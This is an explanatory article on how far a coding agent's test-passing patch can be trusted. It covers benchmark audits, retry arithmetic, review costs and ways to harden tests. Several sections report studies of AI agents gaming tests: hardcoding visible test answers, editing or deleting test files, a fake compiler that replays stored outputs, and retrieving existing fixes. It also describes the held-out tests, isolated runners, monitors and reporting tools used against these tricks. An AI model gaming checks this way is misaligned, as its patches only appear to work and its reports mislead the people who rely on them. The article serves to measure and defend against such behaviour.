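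None of these studies counted security holes separately. Yu and colleagues warn that a patch that passes weak tests may omit an input check and make the program vulnerable. CodeStory's SymPy patch made this kind of mistake, though in an algebra library it only produces a nonsensical point. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to catching such mistakes because test writers have legitimate users in mind, while attackers look for inputs the test writers didn't consider.

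### Correct patches that fail

Most evidence on false rejections comes from benchmark audits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

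The auditors chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, and faulty tests are one reason a model would struggle, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which OpenAI didn't audit.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, use type hints, which are notes showing what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original developers wrote but the task description never mentions, so a patch that does the job without a function of that name fails before any test of its behavior runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One SymPy task described only one of the three issues fixed by the original pull request,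 but the tests covered all three.

Models sometimes passed such tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, so the change was evidently in its training data. A pass on a task like this shows little about whether an agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed before. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, instead.

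OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated screen had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%). Engineers working separately, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

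It sorts most of the faults into four kinds. The examples below apply them to `paginate`, the page-counting function used earlier.

| Fault | What it would look like for `paginate` | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a helper called `ceil_div` that the issue never mentions | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect one page for an empty list, and the issue doesn't mention empty lists | Correct patches fail |
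| Low-coverage tests | Every test uses a page size of 5 | Wrong patches pass |
| Misleading prompt | The issue says to delete the `+ 1`, and a test expects three pages for eleven items | Patches that follow the instructions fail |

Three of the four faults lead to false rejections. The engineers and the AI reviewers disagreed most about the other, low-coverage tests. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI reviewers did so in 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that its automated review errs on the side of leaving tasks unflagged.

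Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of those. Some of these passes could be wrong patches that weak tests accepted, and in others the model may have guessed what behavior the tests checked for.

Most of these false rejections would be less of a problem for a receiver than for a benchmark. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent. In an ordinary project the agent can usually read them, so it would find `get_annotation` in the test file and write a function of that name. Existing tests can still be too strict, for example by requiring an error message to match word for word. But then a test fails and someone looks into it, while a wrong patch that passes gives nobody a reason to look. (An agent that can read a strict test may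 also satisfy it without doing the task, which a later section takes up.)

### Graders that check only behavior

Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, tried to measure both kinds of mistake at once. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the company drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, then ran ten configurations of leading AI models three times on each task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged, separately from the tests, whether each patch had solved the problem.

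| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench, takes its tests from the pull request that made the original change, so those tests were written to check one particular solution. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the tasks as written from scratch. For each task, a person wrote a program that checks what the patched software does, not how its code is organized. That should reduce false rejections in particular, since the result wouldn't depend on whether a patch contains a function called `get_annotation`.

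Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was comparing its own benchmark with a competitor's. It also relied on a language model to judge which patches were correct, and that model's errors would distort both columns. Still, the high rate of false rejections on SWE-bench Pro fits with what OpenAI's engineers found when they read the tasks themselves. A few misjudged patches are also unlikely to explain a difference as large as 24% against 1.1%.

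SWE-ABS's 19.8% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, while Datacurve's 8.5%, as VentureBeat words it, is the share of wrong patches that passed. The two therefore can't be compared directly. Someone who receives a passing patch wants the first kind of figure, and can't calculate it from the second without also knowing how often the agent writes wrong patches.

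## Working out the chance that a passing patch is correct

The chance that a passing patch is correct depends on both the agent and the tests. A receiver can calculate it from three quantities: the share of the agent's patches that are correct, the share of correct patches that pass the tests, and the share of wrong patches that pass.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 60 are correct. If 95% of the correct patches and 25% of the wrong ones pass the tests, then 57 correct patches and 10 wrong ones pass. About 15% of the 67 passing patches are therefore wrong.

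Now suppose the agent gets harder tasks and only 30 of its 100 patches are correct. The tests are exactly as good as before. On average 28.5 correct patches and 17.5 wrong ones pass, so about 38% of the passing patches are wrong.

In general, if p is the share of patches that are correct, a is the share of correct patches that pass and b is the share of wrong patches that pass, then

```
wrong share of passing patches = (1 − p) × b / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)
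```

Raising a barely lowers the share of passing patches that are wrong. If all 60 correct patches had passed in the first example, that share would have fallen only from 14.9% to 14.3%. Cutting b from 25% to 5% instead would have lowered it to 3.4%, so a later section covers how to measure and reduce b.

By Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro, 76% of correct patches pass and 8.5% of wrong ones do. Under the formula, this means about 7% of passing patches are wrong when the agent is right 60% of the time, and about 21% when it is right 30% of the time.

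The same arithmetic applies to any later check. *PatchZero* (2023) used a language model to screen 825 patches from older repair tools, of which 179 (21.7%) were correct. The screen rejected 90.4% of the wrong patches, but also 70 of the correct ones. Of the 171 patches that remained, 62 (36%) were wrong.

The value of b depends on the agent as well as the test suite. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, using a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

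A stronger model's passing solutions can be more trustworthy even if its wrong solutions pass more often, because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and correct solutions always pass. With each model's own b, 12% of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern on HumanEval and a similar benchmark in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. But a receiver who switched to the strong model and kept using the weak model's b of 1.5% would expect only 0.2% of passing solutions to be wrong.

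### Retrying until the tests pass

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has a 90% chance of producing a correct patch that passes, a 2% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes, and an 8% chance of failing the tests. On a hard task, the chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. With one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, 475 correct patches and 60 wrong ones pass, so about 11% of the passing patches are wrong.

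If a script reruns the agent on each task until something passes, up to some limit, the results look like this:

| Attempts allowed | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 60 | 11% |
| 2 | 532 | 103 | 16% |
| 3 | 553 | 139 | 20% |
| 5 | 582 | 196 | 25% |
| 10 | 623 | 279 | 31% |

Going from one attempt to ten gains 148 correct patches and 219 wrong ones.

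The agent doesn't get worse as it goes on. On any one task, if each attempt has a chance c of being correct and passing, and a chance s of passing at all, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct patch after N attempts is

```
(c / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

The first factor, the chance that a passing patch is correct, doesn't depend on N. For a hard task it is 5/15, so two thirds of passing patches are wrong however many attempts the agent gets. The second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as N grows. The mix of tasks also changes, because the agent finishes nearly all the easy tasks on the first attempt and spends later attempts almost entirely on hard ones.

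The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence of whether a patch is correct. In this example, a patch that passes on the first attempt has an 11% chance of being wrong. The chance rises to 43% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 63% if it comes on the third. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar rise in mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight.

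*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) provides comparable evidence for Google's code, though with a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. An agent made 20 independent attempts at each of 178 bugs, and three of the researchers then judged the passing patches by hand. Among bugs that people had reported, 25.6% got at least one passing patch and 17.9% got at least one valid patch, meaning one equivalent to the developers' fix. So for about 30% of the bugs with a passing patch, every passing patch was wrong by that standard. For bugs where a test's result depended on the order in which the tests ran, the figures were 68% and 24%, so about 65% of those with a passing patch had no valid one. The check for those bugs tried only one order.

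How many attempts to allow depends on how much harm a wrong merge does. In the example, the second attempt adds 57 correct patches and 43 wrong ones per 1,000 tasks, and the third adds 21 and 36. If a wrong merge does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile and the third isn't, even if running the agent is free. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, merging even first-attempt passing patches unread does more harm than good on average, because only about eight are correct for each wrong one.

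Stroebl and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on real solutions to HumanEval problems from four Llama and Code Llama models. They counted a wrong solution as four times as bad as a correct one was good, and the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. That limit isn't a good guide today, because these are old models writing short functions, and for some of them the share of wrong solutions rose only slowly with more attempts.

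### When attempts are not independent

The table is calculated as if each attempt at a task had the same chances whatever happened before. But an agent that misreads an issue will often misread it the same way next time. If every attempt repeated the first, ten attempts would give the same result as one, and the wrong share would stay at 11%. Real agents are somewhere between independent attempts and exact repetition, so retrying adds fewer patches, both correct and wrong, than the table shows.

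Treating all tasks as equally hard is a worse mistake. Iyengar gives the example of a model that, on average, solved problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them with ten attempts at each. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Coding agents usually see which tests failed before they try again, which is another reason their attempts aren't independent. The feedback can help an agent find the real fix or satisfy the tests some other way. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks, and from 33% to 38% on tasks that an agent could pass only by violating the description.

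A wrong patch is also much more likely to pass if one model writes both the patch and the tests from the same misunderstanding, and writing more tests may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models false premises about coding tasks and found that having them write more tests did not reliably stop them from selecting wrong solutions.

### When reading the patch pays

Reading a patch is worthwhile when

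```
chance it is wrong × share of errors reading catches × cost of a wrong merge > cost of reading
```

The two cases below use made-up numbers. In both, a passing patch has a 15% chance of being wrong, and a reader catches half of the errors.

- **A small internal tool.** Reading takes 20 minutes, and a wrong merge costs two hours of somebody's time. Reading saves 0.15 × 0.5 × 120 = 9 minutes on average, so it isn't worth it.
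- **Login code.** Reading takes an hour, and a wrong merge costs 40 hours on average, since a few mistakes would let strangers into people's accounts. Reading saves 0.15 × 0.5 × 40 = 3 hours, so it is worth it.

The break-even chance of error is the cost of reading divided by the other two terms, which gives 33% for the tool and 5% for the login code. If the tool's patches came from the agent that is right only 30% of the time, 38% of the passing ones would be wrong, so somebody should read them after all.

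If the reader rejects half of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones, about 8% of the accepted patches are still wrong, so reading the login patch doesn't make it safe.

The 50% catch rate is a guess, and it matters as much as the other terms. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured it for AI reviewers. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 agent-written Django patches at three effort settings. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code but couldn't see the official fix. Depending on the model and the setting, they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. Over all 810 reviews, they rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones.

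At those rates, an AI review would reduce a 15% chance of error to about 10%. It cost nine cents or less on average, so even the small tool could justify one, although somebody still has to look into the rejections. The catch rate itself is uncertain. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behavior that the failing test checked, so some of the "misses" may have been reasonable verdicts. (Shen and Zhang also work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that puts an AI reviewer in front of every change.)

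*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the paper claims that AI reviewers now leave too few errors for people to find. On this view, the first term of the rule has shrunk while reading takes as long as before. Suppose a patch has a 10% chance of error after AI review, and a person catches half of the remaining errors. Reading the small tool's patch then saves 6 minutes on average, which still isn't worth it, while reading the login patch takes one hour and saves 2. The paper's conclusion may well hold for a lot of code, but it can't hold for all code, because the time lost to a wrong merge varies so much.

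### Estimating the inputs from a project's own history

Published rates, such as the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated or the nearly 20% that Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected, describe other agents working on other projects. A team that has merged agent-written patches for a while can estimate its own rate by listing the merged patches that passed the tests and counting how many somebody later reverted or had to fix.

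Suppose 8 out of 200 such patches needed a revert or a later fix. That is 4%, just under the login code's break-even point of 5%, so under the rule a reviewer would not read the patch.

But 4% is almost certainly too low. Some errors haven't shown up yet, especially in recent patches. Users work around some bugs without reporting them, and developers fix others during unrelated work without mentioning the original patch. If the team was already reading patches, the ones its readers rejected aren't in the merged history. Some reverts happen for reasons other than a mistake, which raises the count, but these are usually far fewer than the missed errors.

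Rechecking only the 8 known cases would make this worse, because it could remove some of them but never add any. For this reason, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels, not just the ones a reviewer had disputed.

The team should instead pick some of the other 192 patches at random and read them closely. If 5 out of 50 are wrong, that suggests about 19 wrong patches among the 192, and about 27 out of 200 in total, or 14%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. That is precise enough here, because the whole range lies above the login code's 5% and below the small tool's 33%.

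This gives the share of wrong patches directly, without p, a or b, but a team needs those three to predict the effect of changing its agent or its tests. Iyengar estimates them from a small pilot with known answers. A project could do something similar by restoring the code from before some old bug fixes, having the agent attempt each fix several times, and judging every patch by hand, including those that fail the tests. The agent may have seen the old fixes in training, which would make p look too high. The team would also have to repeat the pilot after switching models, since both p and b can change.

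## Preventing agents from gaming the tests

The formula in the previous section treats b, the share of wrong patches that pass, as something a team can measure and then rely on. But an agent that can read the tests can write code to suit them, and b can then approach 100% however many tests the project has. Here is another patch to `paginate`:

```python
def paginate(total, size):
    if total == 10 and size == 5:
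        return 2
    return total // size + 1
```

It passes both tests, but in all other cases a full last page is still followed by an empty one. The earlier patch that checked for multiples of 5 was also wrong and passed both tests, but a programmer who thought every page held five items could have written it in good faith. This patch has a branch for a single pair of numbers, which no misreading of the bug report would explain.

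*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) draws the same distinction between wrong patches that pass because the tests have gaps and wrong patches that pass because the agent exploited a weakness in the check. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, or test gaming when the check is a test suite. The two cases need different remedies. If the project adds a test for `paginate(9, 3)` that the agent can see, an agent that made an honest mistake learns that page sizes vary, while one that is gaming the tests adds a second branch for that input.

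Besides writing answers for the cases it can see, an agent can weaken, change or delete the tests. It can also interfere with the test run without editing the test files, for example by changing the program that runs the tests or by making the patched code behave differently when it is being tested. Some agents look up the project's own later fix, which is mainly a problem for benchmarks built from old bugs, since a new bug usually has no fix to find.

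### How often agents game tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 hard programming problems, with test cases and a test script that the agents could edit. They held back up to 30% of each problem's test cases without telling the agents. The main comparison covers three products with 2025 models. Nine of the problems had defective tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several right answers.

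| What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote answers for visible cases, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Wrote answers for visible cases, 9 defective problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The rates in the second row come from four, three and two runs, so they don't reliably rank the products. But the gap between the first two rows is too large to be due to chance. All three agents rarely hardcoded the answers when an honest solution could pass the tests, and did so much more often when it couldn't.

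The shortcuts in the third row are harder to classify. For example, an agent may work out small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but don't count it as reward hacking, because it may be the agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve. The receiver gets a wrong patch whether or not it counts as reward hacking.

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified so that no correct solution could pass. They either changed an expected value to contradict the task description, or added a second check that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so every pass meant the agent had disobeyed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On short programming puzzles with a changed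 value, it passed only 2.9%.

Stricter instructions reduced gaming much more on the puzzles than on real projects. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest, although o3 still did so 33% of the time under the strictest wording. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

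Most projects' tests don't contradict each other, so a receiver's rate on small tasks is probably closer to the first row of the table than to 76%. The gap between the tests and the goal can be wider on larger tasks. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the held-out tests, which combined the features. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

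Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, but most of it is poor engineering. A typical database program handled each kind of query correctly but failed when one query combined several features. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most striking was a C "compiler" by Codex that recognized the visible test programs and printed stored results. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded it because it kept whichever version had the higher visible score.

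Newer models still game tests. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out.

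| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. Looking only at which tests passed would give the result in the last row.

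### Restoring the tests and running them elsewhere

The easiest precaution is for the receiver to apply the patch without its changes to existing tests, then run those tests from the project's last trusted version. Zhong and colleagues did this in one version of their experiment by restoring any changed test files before scoring. This precaution worked best against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It doesn't prevent cheating in the program itself, such as the branch for (10, 5).

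Restoring only the test files leaves in place any changes to other files that affect a test run, such as settings, helper scripts and installed packages. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review of one Qwen model's training attempts found changes to the surrounding test machinery in 8.3% of them and changes to the tests themselves in 3.7%.

A receiver can deal with most of these by running the tests on a machine the agent never touched, built from the project's trusted settings, and copying over only the patch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides a good model, in which the agent works in one isolated container and the tests run in another that receives only the agent's committed changes. Changes to the project's settings or its list of required packages then appear in the patch, where somebody can see them. But the patched code has to run alongside the tests, so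 it can still interfere with them.

Restoring the original tests causes problems when a patch is supposed to change them. If an old test expects an empty list to have no pages and the maintainers decide it should have one, a correct patch will fail that test. So receivers also need a flag for patches that touch tests, and it should distinguish new tests from edits to old ones. Good bug fixes usually come with a new test, so flagging every patch that adds one would flag most careful work.

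An edited test is worth investigating, but the explanation is often innocent. In EvilGenie, Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed. The solutions were correct, and Gabor and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to clean up its own files. In a later study of the defective problems, described below, agents edited the test files and still submitted a correct solution in 70 runs.

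### Held-out tests

The branch for (10, 5) fails on any input the agent didn't know about. A receiver can keep a few tests outside the repository or write them after the agent has finished. The next section covers how to choose them.

Held-out tests caught nearly all the outright gaming in EvilGenie. On the sound problems, no program with hard-coded answers passed them. They were less reliable at catching shortcuts. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both the visible and the held-out tests, because both sets came from the same collection and had the same gaps. Some honest attempts failed one held-out test because they missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Those failures are also useful to whoever receives the patch, since they need to know it is wrong even if the agent wasn't gaming the tests.

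An agent can score much higher on visible cases than on held-out ones when it has only a few cases to work from. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other AI agents, eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases and averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. In one of these runs, the agent had written the answers to its two visible cases into the code.

Hiding every test cut cheating to nearly zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. A hidden test can also require something no agent could guess, such as the `get_annotation` function that OpenAI's auditors found. It is better to let agents read the existing tests and hide only additional ones whose requirements follow from the task description.

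### What feedback gives away

Suppose a receiver holds back the test that expects `paginate(9, 3)` to equal 3, and the patch fails it. If the receiver pastes the failure into the next request, the agent can add a branch for (9, 3). Every test then passes, including the held-back one, but `paginate(12, 4)` still returns 4 instead of 3. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to game the tests, since it may fix only the cases it is told about.

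Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, work out how much protection is left. If the agent learns about the held-out cases only through feedback, each possible history of feedback leads to one final program (leaving aside any randomness unrelated to those cases). With M possible histories there are at most M programs the agent could end up with, so the cases have to be misleading about one of those M. With n held-out cases, there is at least a 95% chance that the final program's measured pass rate is within this distance of its true one:

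```
sqrt( ln(2 × M / 0.05) / (2 × n) )
```

With 100 held-out cases and no feedback, there is only one possible feedback history (M = 1), and the limit is 14 percentage points. Five rounds of feedback that reveal only whether the whole set passed allow at most 2^5 = 32 histories, which raises the limit to 19 points. A single report of which of the 100 tests failed allows 2^100 histories and raises the limit to 60 points, which is almost no guarantee.

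These are worst cases, and they assume the held-out cases are a random sample of real use, which a project's tests never quite are. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when Claude agents built machine-learning models for eight datasets. Telling the agents only whether each attempt beat the previous best worked as well as giving them full scores. But each dataset had at least 5,000 examples for checking the models, while a software project might hold back 20 tests. Overfitting appeared when they gave the agents access to the checking data and told them to maximize the score by any means.

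Feedback can do harm even if the agent never sees a test's code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the table's behavior through a demo page. In six runs without access to the suite, the agents scored between 148 and 189 and always produced a real, if unfinished, library. In twelve other runs, they could run the suite and see the names of failed tests.

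Eleven of those twelve scored 221 or 222, and the other never ran the suite and scored 161. But in seven of the eleven, the agent put some of the required behavior, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the scores stayed the same. One GPT-5.5 run delivered no library. The tests accurately measured the table's behavior but couldn't measure whether another project could reuse the table, and the agents with access to the suite often neglected reusability.

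A receiver can reveal less of a held-out test by describing the failed requirement ("the count is wrong when the last page is full") instead of passing on the test's input and expected answer. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the failure report printed the expected answers, and the researchers had to remove them for the second. Even then, three Claude runs had error scores 1.6 to 2 times as high on untouched data as on the data they had worked with. After sending a held-out test's result to the agent, the receiver should treat that test as visible and write a new held-out test.

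### Why no single check is enough

The Qwen Team compares checks by the resources they require, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they resist exploitation. Tests take few resources and are fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only part of the intent. AI reviewers also take few resources and capture more of the intent, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers capture intent well and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them. The team argues that no fixed check stays adequate for long, because a model trained to satisfy it gets better at exploiting whatever it misses.

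Their own training data illustrates this. Even after they had removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access where the task didn't need it, attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time. These figures don't prove that tampering had stopped helping agents pass, since agents may tamper mostly when a task is too hard for them, but they show that agents could still pass by retrieving existing solutions.

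The team then added a monitor that checks the agent's commands and penalizes shortcuts during training. It is updated with new patterns as reviewers discover new shortcuts. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures come from the same monitor, so an attempt that passed using a shortcut it couldn't recognize would be counted as passing without one.

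A receiver isn't training a model, so their checks should lose effectiveness more slowly than checks used in training. The receiver's checks are worth re-examining when the agent's model changes.

### Giving the agent a way to report a broken test

Since agents game defective tests far more than sound ones, a receiver can also give them another option when a test is wrong. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, August 2026) tested this on the nine defective EvilGenie problems. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried each problem five times in each set-up, for 360 runs per set-up. Gomez counted a run as gaming if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited the test files, even if its solution was correct.

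| What the agent had | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the instructions against gaming | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting a problem with the tests | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The agents solved about as many problems with the tool and the policy (52.5%) as without them (50.6%). Of the 154 reports they filed, 153 named the actual defect, so a maintainer would know which test to repair. Zhong and colleagues had found a similar effect with a simpler option that let the agent stop and ask for a person. It lowered the rate at which GPT-5 gamed contradictory tests from 54% to 9% and o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

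The 23.6% starting rate is higher than a typical model's because Gomez dropped six models that rarely gamed the tests. Nine problems is also a small sample, and the rate ranged from 2.5% on one to 77.5% on another. The tool's instructions told the agent that reporting was always preferable to gaming, so some of the tool's effect may come from that instruction.

All 19 runs that still involved gaming under the combined set-up came from two Gemini models. In 15 of them, the agent edited the test files, which a receiver can undo by restoring the originals. But restoring them doesn't fix a defect in the tests themselves. If one of `paginate`'s tests expects no pages for an empty list and another expects one, no patch can pass both without gaming them. If the agent reports the conflict, someone can at least decide which test is right.

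## Measuring and strengthening a project's tests

Keeping an agent from tampering with the tests doesn't help much if the tests check too little. A receiver can measure how much they check by looking at which lines of the patch they run, or by adding deliberate mistakes to the patch and seeing whether any test fails.

### Which lines the tests run

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The useful figure for a receiver is the coverage of the lines the patch added or changed. If no test runs one of those lines, passing the tests gives no evidence about whether that line is correct.

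A test can run a line without checking it, though. The `paginate` patch that looks for multiples of 5 has three lines. The test with ten items runs the condition and the first `return`, and the test with eleven items runs the condition and the last `return`, so together they cover every line of a wrong patch. They would cover the same lines even if they ignored what the function returned.

Decision coverage is a stricter measure that counts the branches the tests take, and these two tests take both. Multiple condition coverage is stricter still. It requires every combination of true and false among the conditions in a decision, so a decision with n conditions needs 2^n tests. The multiples-of-5 patch has a single condition, so the two tests cover it fully by this measure too. But the patch with the stored answer, which begins `if total == 10 and size == 5`, has four combinations, and the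 tests cover only two. One of the missing combinations is ten items with a page size other than 5. A test of that combination, `paginate(10, 2)`, returns 6 instead of 5.

No kind of coverage can flag code that the agent should have written but didn't, and such omissions are common. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. Of the 101 that failed the official tests, 76 had left out some required behavior.

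### Planting errors on purpose

In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to the program, such as altering a constant or reversing a condition, and runs the tests on the result, which is called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have caught (or "killed") the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants they catch. Here are four mutants of the correct fix, `(total + size - 1) // size`:

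| Change | 10 items, size 5 (should be 2) | 11 items, size 5 (should be 3) | 9 items, size 3 (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the `- 1` | **3** | 3 | **4** |
| Replace `- 1` with `- 2` | 2 | **2** | 3 |
| Replace `size - 1` with `4` | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Divide by `5` instead of `size` | 2 | 3 | **2** |

Wrong answers are in bold. The project's two tests catch the first two mutants and miss the others. Both survivors have a fixed number where the page size belongs, so the tests must all use the same page size. The test with nine items at three per page, which exposed the multiples-of-5 patch earlier, catches both survivors. A receiver can find this gap in the tests without suspecting any particular mistake in the patch.

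Some surviving mutants don't indicate a gap in the tests. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more behaves identically, so no test can catch it. Somebody has to look at each survivor to see whether a test could catch it. Large programs yield tens of thousands of mutants, but someone reviewing a patch can limit the work to mutants of the changed lines.

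Mutation results are harder to interpret when the patch is wrong. In the multiples-of-5 patch, changing `total % 5` to `total % size` produces a mutant that passes both tests and is a correct program. The surviving mutant is still useful because it draws attention to whether the 5 should be the page size. But if a tool writes a test to catch this mutant and takes the expected value from the patch, the test will require four pages for nine items at three to a page, and the project will have a test that rejects the correct fix.

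In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), a language model wrote tests from a code change that contained a planted error. Some of those tests failed on the sound code and passed on the faulty code, and the paper calls them "fault-enforcing". Only 0.2% of the cases the researchers could compare fit the alternative explanation that the model expected the program's old behavior and the planted error restored it. Planted errors may not resemble real bugs, so it is uncertain whether tests written this way would also enforce real bugs.

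### Do the scores predict which bugs tests will find?

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test suites of fixed sizes from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage caught more mutants, largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted the number caught no better than line coverage did. They recommend using coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target.

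How well mutants measure a test suite depends on how closely they resemble real bugs. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this on 357 real bugs in five programs. Suites that caught more mutants also caught more real bugs, even after the researchers accounted for coverage. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues reported that this correlation nearly vanished among suites of equal size.

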